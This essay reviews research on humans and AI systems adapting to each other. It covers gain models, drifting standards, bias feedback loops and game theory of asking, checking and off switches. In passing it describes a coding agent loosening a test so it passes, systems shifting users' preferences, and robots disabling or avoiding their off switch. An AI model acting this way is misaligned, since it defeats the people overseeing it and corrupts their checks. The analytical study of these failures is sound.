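In *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (2017), Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues simulated a human and a machine that both learn from the same error. With some settings the pair stalled or lost coordination. They learned fastest when the machine's learning rate was medium. The researchers then had people control a cursor under a distortion while the machine adapted to them. People again performed best with medium learning rates, and they also rated those rates best.

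This is probably the closest experimental counterpart to the two-gain equation. In the simulations, however, the machine's best rate hardly depended on the human, while in the equation it depends entirely on the human's gain. Perhaps people change their own rate of correction to suit the machine, as McRuer's pilots did. If so, designers could choose a moderate rate for everyone without measuring each user.

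### Teams with a synthetic pilot

Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and their colleagues studied coordination in teams of three that operated a simulated drone. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone, and a photographer took pictures of targets. The teammates communicated by text. No one could do the job alone, because the pilot needed the navigator's altitude limits and the photographer needed the pilot to fly at a suitable height.

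In the main experiment, all 30 teams had a human navigator and a human photographer. In ten teams the pilot was a computer model of human thinking, in ten it was another untrained participant, and in ten it was an experimenter who followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right time. Each team flew five missions of about 40 minutes. The teams with the experimenter as pilot did best. Teams with the computer model had overall scores similar to teams with an untrained pilot, but they were slower to deal with each target.

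Teams with the synthetic pilot also shared less information, and the pilot rarely offered any before being asked. The researchers analysed the sequence of messages over time and found that coordination was most rigid in these teams, loosest in the novice teams, and in between in the teams with the expert. They concluded that a team needs coordination stable enough to rely on and loose enough to change when something unexpected happens.

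With only ten teams of each kind, this evidence is only suggestive. The expert pilot was also better at the job, so moderate stability may be a sign of a good team and not the reason for it. The synthetic pilot had limited English and couldn't change its habits much, so its human teammates did most of the adjusting. In the two-gain equation, a partner with a gain near zero never causes an oscillation, but such a partner made these teams slower and left them missing information. Current language models are far better at conversation, so a repeat of the experiment could come out differently.

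### A simulated person in place of a person

An experiment can show that mutual adaptation helps only if it compares it with adaptation by one side. Li and Song (2025) report such a comparison in *Co-Alignment* and argue from it that AI systems and people should adapt to each other, instead of AI systems alone adapting to people, although their experiment used a neural network in place of a human.

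In the main task, an AI agent has to cross an eight-by-eight grid while avoiding obstacles. The agent sees only the nine squares around it, while its partner, a simulated human, sees the whole map and sends hints such as "N" or "3". Reaching the goal adds 50 points to the score, each step subtracts 1, each collision subtracts 5, and each symbol in a message subtracts 0.05. Attempts end after 80 steps. Each time the simulated human receives a message, it has a 10% chance of revising how it communicates. It also garbles 5% of its own symbols.

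When both partners could adapt, the pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the agent could. Across all attempts, including failed ones, pairs averaged about 54 steps instead of 60. Li and Song also report that mutual adaptation rose from 27% to 90%, but this increase is not very informative because the comparison condition held the human's behaviour fixed.

The comparison has a larger problem. Besides lacking a partner who could adapt, the one-way version had no component for learning a shared code, no component for matching the two networks' internal representations, and no instructor to give guidance. Any of these differences could account for the gain of 15 percentage points. The results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. When the researchers varied the parts and settings of their two-way system, the best variant succeeded in only 15.6% of attempts,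 far below the 85.5% in the main result.

The method also depends on penalising each partner for moving too far from its original behaviour. If a partner exceeds its allowance, the penalty grows until training pulls it back. This is a sensible way to stop two learners from continually readjusting to each other, and a developer could apply it to an AI system, but no one can retrain an engineer with a penalty on how much her habits change. Li and Song acknowledge that they need tests with human participants, and that 80-step attempts leave the long-term effects unknown.

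### How often was the adaptation really two-way?

Of the 82 papers that Kumar and colleagues reviewed, they classed 69 (84%) as describing two-way adaptation, five as one-way, four as both and four as unclear. But they were looking for two-way adaptation and required it for inclusion, so the 84% mostly reflects how they chose the papers rather than how common two-way adaptation is. They also found papers that used terms like "mutual learning" for one-sided adaptation, such as one on a prosthetic hand that learned to recognise its wearer's muscle signals.

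Papers labeled two-way did not necessarily measure change on both sides. One such paper simulated a prosthetic leg and had no participants. Of the 77 papers in the review's main table, 23 reported no participants and another 15 had fewer than ten. The reviewers considered only eight samples large enough to be significant.

The most common performance measures were effectiveness (24 papers), efficiency (15) and accuracy (10), though it was often unclear what "accuracy" referred to. Only two papers reported learning rates, the closest of these measures to gain (how strongly each side responds). In one of them, by Madduri and colleagues, seven people used muscle signals to follow a moving target while a decoder adapted to them. Without some measure of gain, researchers can't tell whether a pair has settled or is still slowly oscillating, or which side's adjustments made it settle.

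Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, instead included only studies with real people. They found 133, published between 2007 and 2024. Most were about assigning roles and coordinating work, and few were about how a team improves over a long period. In many studies, delegation went one way, either from people to the agent or from the agent to people. Studies in which it went both ways were much rarer, and most of them were about creative work such as drawing. The usual measures were task results and people's ratings of trust, usefulness and satisfaction. The ratings show how a person felt about the agent, but neither measure shows whether the agent changed in response to the person.

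Kumar and colleagues' table doesn't include how long each study ran, but they describe most of the research as laboratory work and call for longer studies. One exception is a study in which families kept a small robot at home for a month. Short experiments would miss an overshoot that builds up over weeks of saved instructions and software updates.

The reviews therefore can't establish how often human-AI adaptation is truly two-way. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) had already listed the interaction between changes in people and changes in an AI system as a research need, because people often respond to automation in ways that designers did not predict. The small samples and the lack of data on both sides suggest that this research is still needed.

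### Two loops with different goals

An operator and a system can also work against each other because they are correcting towards different targets. In that case the pair settles where the two corrections cancel:

settling point = (a × operator's target + b × system's target) / (a + b).

Suppose the engineer wants four questions an hour, while the agent's training pushes it towards ten. With gains of 0.3 for her and 0.6 for the agent, they settle at eight. Each round she pushes the number down by 1.2 and the agent pushes it back up by the same amount, so it stops changing. This could look like agreement, but she is still complaining every hour. If she triples her gain to 0.9, the settling point drops only to 6.4, and the combined gain rises to 1.5, closer to the limit of 2 at which the pair stops being stable.

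Schrills and Franke (2026) describe the same kind of conflict in words in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*. They model the human and the machine as two control loops joined at a shared task. Each loop takes in information, compares the situation with a goal and acts on the difference. In one of their examples, the manager of an online community wants to mentor newcomers, but the software that sorts posts has learned to reward short, punitive replies, so the two work against each other.

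The model uses three criteria to assess the coupling. Input adequacy means that the human and the machine have enough correct information between them. In emergency care, for example, software may hold a patient's records while a nurse knows that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more staff time. Reference consonance means that their goals and methods don't contradict each other, though they needn't be identical. Output operativity means that each one's output helps the other to act. A thermostat's output is more operative if it proposes lowering the living room to 20°C for two hours than if it only reports a high electricity price.

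When one of these qualities falls below the level a party wants, that party runs a smaller corrective loop, perhaps by supplying a missing document or changing a setting. If the engineer keeps rejecting edits, she can diagnose the problem by checking whether the agent lacks a file, is pursuing a different goal, or is producing edits too long to review. Each problem needs a different fix, and complaining more strongly would solve none of them.

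Schrills and Franke call the model a conceptual framework that still needs empirical validation. It has no gains or delays, so it can't predict whether a pair will settle. The smaller loops could also interfere with each other. If the engineer and the agent both noticed that edits were too long to review, both might shorten them, and they would be back at 32 lines. Reference consonance means only that the pair agree on a standard, and that standard could be wrong.

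### Observability, predictability and directability

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed three requirements for people and machines whose work depends on each other. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's state, knowledge and plans. Predictability means each behaves consistently enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does. The two-gain equation helps explain why these matter, because each gives the parties a way to keep their combined correction from getting too large.

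Observability lets one party correct only what the other has left uncorrected. If the engineer can read the agent's notes, she can see that it has removed nine of the ten extra lines, and she needs to ask for only one more. The two are then taking turns instead of correcting simultaneously. A system can also help operators observe themselves. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, propose that assistants show power, rail and air-traffic controllers patterns in their own decisions, so that the controllers notice their biases. They don't report a test of this. But as the National Academies point out, a more transparent system helps only once the operator is paying attention to it.

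Predictability matters because the engineer's best gain depends on the agent's. Suppose the agent has a gain of 0.1, and over several months the engineer has learned to correct with a gain of 0.9, so that together they remove the whole error in one round. The developer then releases a version with a gain of 1.2. Alone, this version would do much better than the old one, turning an error of 10 into −2 instead of 9. But if the engineer keeps her habit, the gains add up to 2.1 and the error goes from 10 to −11 to 12.1. Wang and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues that makes a similar point about accuracy: an update can improve an AI system and still harm the team if its new behavior conflicts with what users have learned to expect. Developers could reduce the risk by telling users how a new version responds differently to corrections, as well as how it scores.

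Bansal and colleagues also found that people better understand when an AI system will fail if its errors follow a simple and consistent pattern. An engineer might therefore work better with an agent that always mishandles dates than with one that makes slightly fewer mistakes at random.

Directability lets the pair decide who corrects. The engineer could turn off the agent's notes on edit length, which sets its gain to zero, or delete her own instruction and leave length to the agent. In the US Air Force's automatic ground-collision system, a fixed rule decides this, and the system takes over the controls when a fighter is about to hit the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but warn that it may make pilots complacent.

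Designers must also decide who changes the division of work. The system decides in adaptive automation, and the operator decides in what the National Academies call adaptable automation. Adaptable automation is more predictable to the operator because she knows when a change is coming and can prepare for it. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that adaptable versions generally did better on workload, task performance and people's preferences, but the review had few studies to draw on. However, the operator may be too busy to make the change when she most needs it. It may work better for the system to propose changes and the operator to approve them, but a busy operator may also approve these proposals without reading them.

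## Can mutual adjustment shift the standard it should hold?

An operator and an AI system can stop disagreeing either because the system has improved or because the operator has come to expect less. Suppose a customer's contract lists 100 things a program must do, and an engineer wants her coding agent to write a test for each. The agent writes 60 tests. She complains, and the next week it writes more. Meanwhile, she gets used to what it delivers and begins to regard some items on the list as too minor to test. Her reference standard is drifting, and it can drift without either party noticing.

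### Four outcomes with the same record of disagreement

Each week the agent closes a fraction a of the gap between the engineer's standard and its output, while her standard moves a fraction b of the gap towards its output:

next output = output + a × (standard − output)

next standard = standard − b × (standard − output).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the initial gap of 40 raises the output by 12 in the first week, to 72, and lowers the standard by 4, to 96. The gap is now 24, so in the second week the output rises by 7.2 and the standard falls by 2.4. The agent always moves three times as far as the engineer does. By the time they meet, it has covered 30 of the original 40 and she has covered 10, so both are at 90. If a and b swap values, both end up at 70. In general,

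tests missing at the end = initial gap × b / (a + b).

| a (agent) | b (engineer's standard) | Gap in successive weeks | Both settle at | Tests missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 40, 24, 14.4, 8.6 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 40, 24, 14.4, 8.6 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 40, 24, 14.4, 8.6 | 70 | 30 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40, 24, 14.4, 8.6 | 60 | 40 |

The gap shrinks at the same rate in every row because the rate depends only on a + b. A manager who tracked how much the engineer and her agent disagreed would see the same improvement whether the program ended up with all its tests or with 40 missing, so their agreement is no evidence that the work is correct.

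When an operator and a system have different fixed targets, the operator at least keeps complaining, but when mutual adjustment shifts the standard itself, she becomes satisfied and stops.

A system that adapts readily helps only if the operator's standard is better than its own. If the agent had started with 100 tests and the engineer had wanted only 60, fractions of 0.3 and 0.1 in the model would have brought both to 70. The agent would have discarded 30 useful tests to match her preference more closely.

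This is a problem for Gutoreva and colleagues, who argue that alignment must come from the design of the human-AI pair. They suggest measuring how closely the pair are coupled partly by how far the person's conclusions differ from the AI system's suggestions. That difference falls identically in every row of the table. Once the engineer and her agent have settled at 90 tests, they also look just like a pair who had always thought 90 were enough, so somebody has to read the contract to discover that ten are missing.

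### Adding a fixed outside reference

Suppose the engineer does reread the contract every week, and that this moves her standard a fraction c of the way back to 100:

next standard = standard − b × (standard − output) + c × (100 − standard).

The output stops changing only when it equals the standard. The middle term is then zero, so the standard stops changing only when it equals 100. As long as a and c are above zero and the corrections aren't strong enough to overshoot, the output and the standard both return to 100, however small c is.

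A small pull can take a long time to restore the standard, though. With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the standard dips to 94 in the third week and then recovers, and both numbers are within 1 of the target after 23 weeks. If a and b swap values, the standard falls to about 81 and the recovery takes 99 weeks. In that case, a program released after 12 weeks would have about 77 of its 100 tests.

The reference also has to stay fixed. Suppose the engineer keeps her own checklist of the contract's requirements, and she or the agent trims it to match what the agent delivers. If the checklist moves 5% of the way towards the output each week, then with the original fractions all three settle at about 93. She would check the work conscientiously every week and still end up only three tests better off than if she had never looked. The agent that loosened a test to make it pass did the same kind of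 damage, because it changed what was supposed to measure its work.

These equations treat a standard as a single number that moves at a constant rate, which is too simple. Their most important assumption is that b is above zero, meaning that people's standards move towards what a machine gives them.

### From people to a machine and back to people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides good experimental evidence for this movement. The researchers showed 50 people 100 sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of 300 new sets.

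The network amplified the error because people's answers were inconsistent as well as slightly skewed. Those answers were correct only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained a network on correct answers with a 3% skew added, it reproduced the skew without amplifying it. When they trained one on random answers with the same skew, it answered "more sad" every time. The random answers had no other pattern to learn, so the network could predict them best by always giving the more common one. A model trained on an engineer's careless approvals could exaggerate her leniency in the same way.

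A new group of 50 people then judged faces alongside the network trained on human answers. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last 50 trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they weren't copying it. By the end, their own criterion for sadness had shifted about three-quarters of the way to the network's. In the drift model, this corresponds very roughly to a b of 0.23 for every 50 trials, with a at zero because the network didn't adapt to them.

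Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. A third group then worked with the second group's answers and picked up no measurable bias. They changed their answers in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who worked with the network.

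To find out why the network had more influence, the researchers swapped the labels. People who thought the network was another person still became biased, though less so, reaching 55.3% in the last trials. People who saw human answers labelled as an AI system's reached 54.6%. The network's more consistent skew and people's beliefs about machines therefore both seem to have contributed.

The researchers describe this as a feedback loop, but they followed the error through only one cycle. They did not train another network on the last group's answers, so it's unclear whether the error would have kept growing. They also left open how long the effect lasts. And people judging faces at a glance have little to check their answers against, whereas an engineer can reread a contract.

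In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was equally inaccurate but erred in both directions. With the biased algorithm, people's estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for longer, and they overestimated by 5 points. This is about a fifth of the algorithm's bias, so people's standards moved much less than in the task with the faces.

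People greatly underestimated the biased algorithm's effect on them. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equal influence from both. Likewise, after the engineer has begun to accept 90 tests, she may still be sure that she wants 100.

People may pick up a system's bias just from seeing its output, with no chance to correct the system. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, only about 44% of financial managers are men of any race. The researchers asked 100 people which of six photographed people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group who saw abstract patterns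 instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

### From one operator to her colleagues

Colleagues might notice that the engineer's standard has slipped, unless they have picked up the same habits from her or from the agent. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested whether an AI system's language carries over into conversations between people. They had 97 people use ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the assistant warm and empathetic for some participants and formal for others. Each participant then discussed the task face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

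Anyone who discusses customer complaints will use words like "response", so the researchers counted how many words in each remark the participant's own assistant had also used, and compared this with the overlap for an assistant of the other kind. The overlap averaged 3.00 words for the participant's own assistant and 2.79 for the other kind. Participants therefore carried over about one extra word in every five remarks, a small effect but probably not due to chance (p = 0.02).

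In their second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams worked on a puzzle over video. A voice assistant played recorded hints, which were useful for half the teams and useless for the others. After the assistant used its own term for part of the puzzle, teams used that term 6 percentage points more often than they otherwise would have. The increase was about 14 points when the assistant had a human-sounding voice and 3 when it sounded robotic. Based on the timing of topics in the transcripts, Riedl and colleagues also report that the assistant affected which topics teams paid attention to and when. These effects appeared even where people said they had little trust in the assistant.

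With only five teams for each combination of voice and hints, the differences between versions of the assistant are uncertain. People can also borrow a word without adopting a standard, so someone who picks up "sorry" from a chatbot may have the same idea as before of how to treat a customer. But words can affect what people check. If the agent describes loosening the test as fixing a "flaky" test, one that fails at random, and the engineer repeats this to a colleague, the colleague may never ask whether the program was at fault.

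### Which preferences should judge the system?

An agent rewarded for satisfying the engineer gains if her standard falls, because it can then please her with fewer tests.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of this kind of training, the Markov decision process, a system repeatedly chooses an action, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in, and let the system's actions change that state of mind. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to all the functions the person could come to have, in which case someone has to decide which of the person's preferences count.

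In one example, a system can recommend conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first Bob has no interest in them, and he scores being recommended one at −100 and not being recommended one at 10. A single recommendation makes him a believer, and he then scores further recommendations at 100 and their absence at −100. The system should never recommend conspiracy theories according to his earlier preferences, but always should according to his later ones.

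An apparently fair solution is to score each step by what Bob wants at the time. Over n steps, the totals are

always recommending: −100 + 100 × (n − 1)

never recommending: 10 × n.

Over two steps, the system scores 20 if it never recommends and 0 if it always does. Over three steps, always recommending scores 100 and never recommending scores 30, and the gap grows with more steps. With three or more steps, the system therefore does better by converting Bob, although he objected when it began.

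Judging by Bob's original preferences would prevent this if the developers recorded them before he became a believer. If they recorded them afterwards, the system would keep him a believer and draw him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Judging by his final preferences gives the system even more freedom, because nothing he wanted earlier counts. They think standard training on human feedback resembles this approach, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them, which may help explain sycophancy.

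Making the system short-sighted is not enough either. It would protect Bob, because converting him brings a reward only at the third step. But clickbait brings a reward immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system trained on longer-term results would learn to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits harmful influence or forbids too much. The strictest, which they propose, allows influence only if the result is at least as good as having no system by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Under this rule, the system could do nothing for Bob. The scores are invented, so the examples show that each rule can fail but not how often. The possibility of failure is enough to undermine any claim that satisfying the operator is a safe goal by itself.

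The contract in the drift model avoids part of the difficulty because it records what the customer wants, which doesn't depend on what the engineer has got used to. A fixed reference taken from the engineer herself, such as her instructions from the first Monday, would be open to the lock-in objection.

### Shared awareness and lost control

Many designers hope to prevent such failures by keeping the operator well informed. Their approach draws on the theory of team situation awareness, in which teammates coordinate by noticing the same things, understanding them in the same way and expecting the same developments. The theory assumes that further interaction brings teammates' differing understandings closer together and corrects mistakes. In a March 2026 commentary, *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail with AI agents that make and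 revise their own plans.

An operator may agree with each of an agent's sensible results and conclude that she is in control, even though the way the agent chooses what to do may have changed without any of the results showing it. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling". For example, the engineer and her agent might both know that all the tests pass and that the release is due on Friday, while only the agent's log shows that it has begun to favour passing tests over working software.

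Lou and colleagues give two reasons why more interaction might not help. The first is that each small step can be defensible on its own, so people may never object to the total change. The second, which states the drift model in words, is that the operator's feedback is partly a product of the agent's earlier work. If she approves an edit because she learned what an edit should look like from forty earlier ones, her approval gives the agent little information that it didn't supply itself.

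The commentary presents no data, so it can't show how often people lose control in this way. But it does identify a cause of error that the drift model leaves out. In Lou and colleagues' account, the engineer could keep her standard at 100 and still go wrong because she can't see how the agent is making its decisions. Better logs would help with that problem, but they wouldn't help with the drift model's, where she could see everything the agent did and still go wrong because her standard had dropped.

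Lou and colleagues recommend checkpoints at which a human must reauthorise the agent, for instance before it goes beyond its original task or commits resources it can't recover. A checkpoint stops the work, but a person still has to judge it. If the engineer has come to accept 90 tests, she will approve 90 at the checkpoint too.

### Telling learning from drift

One objection is that standards should change when people learn. Perhaps the customer no longer uses ten of the features in the contract, and the engineer realised this because the agent kept leaving them out. Her standard of 90 would then be better than the original 100, and returning to 100 would waste her time. A rule that treated every change of standard as drift would prevent people from learning from the systems they use.

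People can't tell from the way a standard moves whether it is getting better or worse. In the experiment with the dots, people who worked with the accurate algorithm became more accurate, with their average error falling from 15.0 points to 13.5, while those who worked with the biased algorithm became more biased. In both cases, their own estimates moved towards the algorithm's answers. At the end of each trial, participants saw the algorithm's answer but not the true percentage, so they had little evidence of whether their estimates were improving.

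Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad and wants more nudges. They give Diana the same scores as Bob, so no calculation from the scores alone could recommend nudging her while protecting him. People who think Diana's change is good and Bob's is bad must be relying on something other than the scores, such as the benefits of exercise or the fact that the theories are false.

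To tell learning from drift, an organisation needs evidence from outside the interaction. It should first find out whether the operator's standard has changed, since the operator may not know. The engineer could save thirty edits from the first week, along with her verdicts, and judge them again in the tenth week, mixed with new ones and with the old verdicts hidden. If she now approves edits she once rejected, her standard has changed. She should then be able to give a reason that someone who has never used the agent can check. "The customer dropped this feature in March" is such a reason, but "these tests never seemed to matter" could just as easily come from drift.

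A comparison between operators would be stronger evidence. Suppose a firm had engineers work on the same program, some with an agent that writes too few tests and others with one that writes too many. Both groups' standards should move towards the same number of tests if the engineers were learning what the program needs, but towards their own agent's output if they were drifting. Riedl and colleagues used similar logic when they compared each person's words with those of the other kind of assistant. The comparison would fail if both agents shared a fault, as two agents built on the same model might, because both groups would then drift in the same direction and appear to be learning.

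The most direct evidence is what happens when people use the program. If the engineer's standard fell from 100 tests to 90 and customers reported no more faults than before, she was probably right to relax it. But this evidence arrives late, and rare faults may not show up for years. Until then, the firm could keep the contract as its reference and change it only with the customer's agreement, so that neither the engineer nor the agent could revise it while working. The engineer could still argue that ten of the tests are pointless, but she would have to persuade the customer, whose expectations the agent hadn't shaped.

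This works because someone can check whether the tests serve their purpose. Other standards, such as how long an edit should be or how much the agent should explain, are closer to matters of taste. If the engineer wanted 40-line edits in January and is happy with 80-line edits in June, there may be no outside fact that shows whether she has learned to read longer edits or has just stopped minding them.

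## Can rules for asking and checking protect the human?

Even when an operator and an AI system agree on the standard, they must still decide when the system asks and when the operator checks. Game theorists study such problems by giving each party a payoff for every combination of choices and working out which combinations would last. In several of their results, a system has reason to defer to a person, or there is a limit on how much it can gain at her expense, but these results depend on conditions that ordinary approval routines often don't meet.

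### Learning the goal from the human

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a fixed number or set of numbers that only the human knows. Both know the probability distribution θ was drawn from. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

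Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching. In one of their examples the two make office supplies, and

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples.

The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this would infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot infers that her preference is weak, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

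The trick fails if the robot misreads her. The solution describes the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work how they would choose among several equally good solutions. An engineer and a new coding agent have not coordinated in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers a way for both to learn from repeated interaction, but compares their reward with only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the two share a simple code from the start. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 without the shared code and 100 with it.

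The robot also has trouble when it serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people with different aims may mislead the robot about their preferences to get more of what they want. The standard game also treats θ as fixed, so it leaves out systems that change what people want.

Researchers have made more progress on scale. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with about 10^400. The paper suggests that in a coding task, θ could be the set of tests that a program should pass. Such an agent would treat the tests it can see as evidence of what the engineer wants, and would gain nothing by loosening a test unless she wanted it loosened.

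### Accepting the off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. The action is worth U to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

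Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If it waits and she allows the action only when U is positive, the average rises to 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

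The result weakens as the human makes more mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot does better by acting at once when e is above one third. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, any chance of a mistake makes acting at once better. Acting without waiting is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that badly underestimates what it knows is of little use. They also note that if the robot can learn about U in some other way, it may do better by disabling the switch, learning U, and then deciding for itself.

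Waiting must also have no downside. If the operator approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, so even a slight delay or annoyance would make acting the better choice.

Private information can have the same effect even with a rational human and a robot that shares her goals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files that suits either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the human knows which version her computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new. Code for the new version crashes a computer running the old one (−5), while code for the old version merely fails on the new one (−1).

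If the assistant always asks, the human's best rule is to approve only when she has the new version, and their average payoff is (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses her, and she might struggle to distinguish it from one that does so for worse reasons. A little communication between the two can make the best assistant defer less, though if either could tell the other everything it had observed, the other could safely decide alone.

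*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers programming errors. In its example, a robot has a 10% chance of having a plus sign where its reward function should have a minus. In half of those cases, the robot assigns a value of 54 to an action that is worth -50 to the human, and it takes that action even if she tells it to shut down. These cases alone lower her expected result by 2.5, and the most she can gain is 2, so her expected result is negative. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, her expected result rises to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works, the faulty version will do so. This is a serious limitation, because people want an off switch mainly for cases when something else has gone wrong.

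### Play or ask, trust or oversee

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions and adds penalties for asking and checking. It leaves an existing AI agent's behaviour unchanged and adds a control layer that decides when to consult a human. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The AI then chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee.

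| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

Only one of the four combinations gives the human any control.

Their main theorem applies when the interaction is a potential game, in which a single quantity, the potential, tracks both parties' incentives. Whenever one party changes its behaviour and the other doesn't, its own value changes by exactly as much as the potential. Each party's value then has two parts:

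AI's value = potential + a term that depends only on the human's behaviour

human's value = potential + a term that depends only on the AI's behaviour.

Suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in one situation and gains 3. The human's behavior hasn't changed, so the AI's second term hasn't either, and the potential must have risen by 3. The human therefore gains 3 plus any change in her own second term. If that term fell by 5, perhaps because she valued being consulted, she would be 2 worse off. Overman and Bayati rule this out by assuming that her second term doesn't fall when the AI asks less, which they call the ask-burden assumption. This gives the theorem that if the AI doesn't lose by switching from asking to playing, neither does the human.

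The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two parties identical payoffs, but this makes the theorem nearly trivial, because whatever benefits one then benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different payoffs, in which the human's only remedy is to shut the system down. To satisfy the ask-burden assumption in that version, they require that the proposed action be worth at least as much to the human as to the AI. An action worth 4 to the AI and −10 to the human fails this requirement, yet people want oversight to catch actions of this kind.

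The theorem also assumes that the human's behaviour is fixed. A further result covers a series of switches from asking to playing, but it makes the same assumption. In co-regulation, the human's behaviour changes and the AI responds to that change.

### How a pair can settle where nobody checks

A game with a single decision shows what can go wrong. Suppose an unchecked action does an expected harm of 5, asking costs 1, overseeing costs 2, and a check removes all the harm. As in the table above, a check happens only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Both parties receive the same payoff:

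| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −5 | −7 |
| AI asks | −6 | −3 |

Ask-and-oversee has the best payoff, −3. But if the pair are at play-and-trust, neither can improve the payoff alone. If only the AI changes, it asks a question that nobody considers, and the payoff falls to −6. If only the human changes, she puts effort into vigilance that she can't use, and the payoff falls to −7. Both combinations are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party gains by changing its choice alone.

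Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Asking is worthwhile only if 5 times the chance that the human oversees is greater than the loss of 1 from asking, so she must oversee more than 20% of the time. Overseeing is worthwhile only if the AI asks more than 40% of the time. If both rates start below these levels, the AI has reason to ask less and the human has reason to oversee less, and they end up at play-and-trust.

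Suppose the pair start at ask-and-oversee, and during a busy week the human lapses into trusting. The payoff drops from −3 to −6. The AI then stops asking, which raises it to −5. This step is consistent with the theorem because it benefits both parties, but the payoff is still 2 lower than at the start, and it would fall further if the human resumed overseeing while the AI still wasn't asking. The theorem doesn't prevent this loss because it covers only changes by the AI, and the loss began with the human's lapse.

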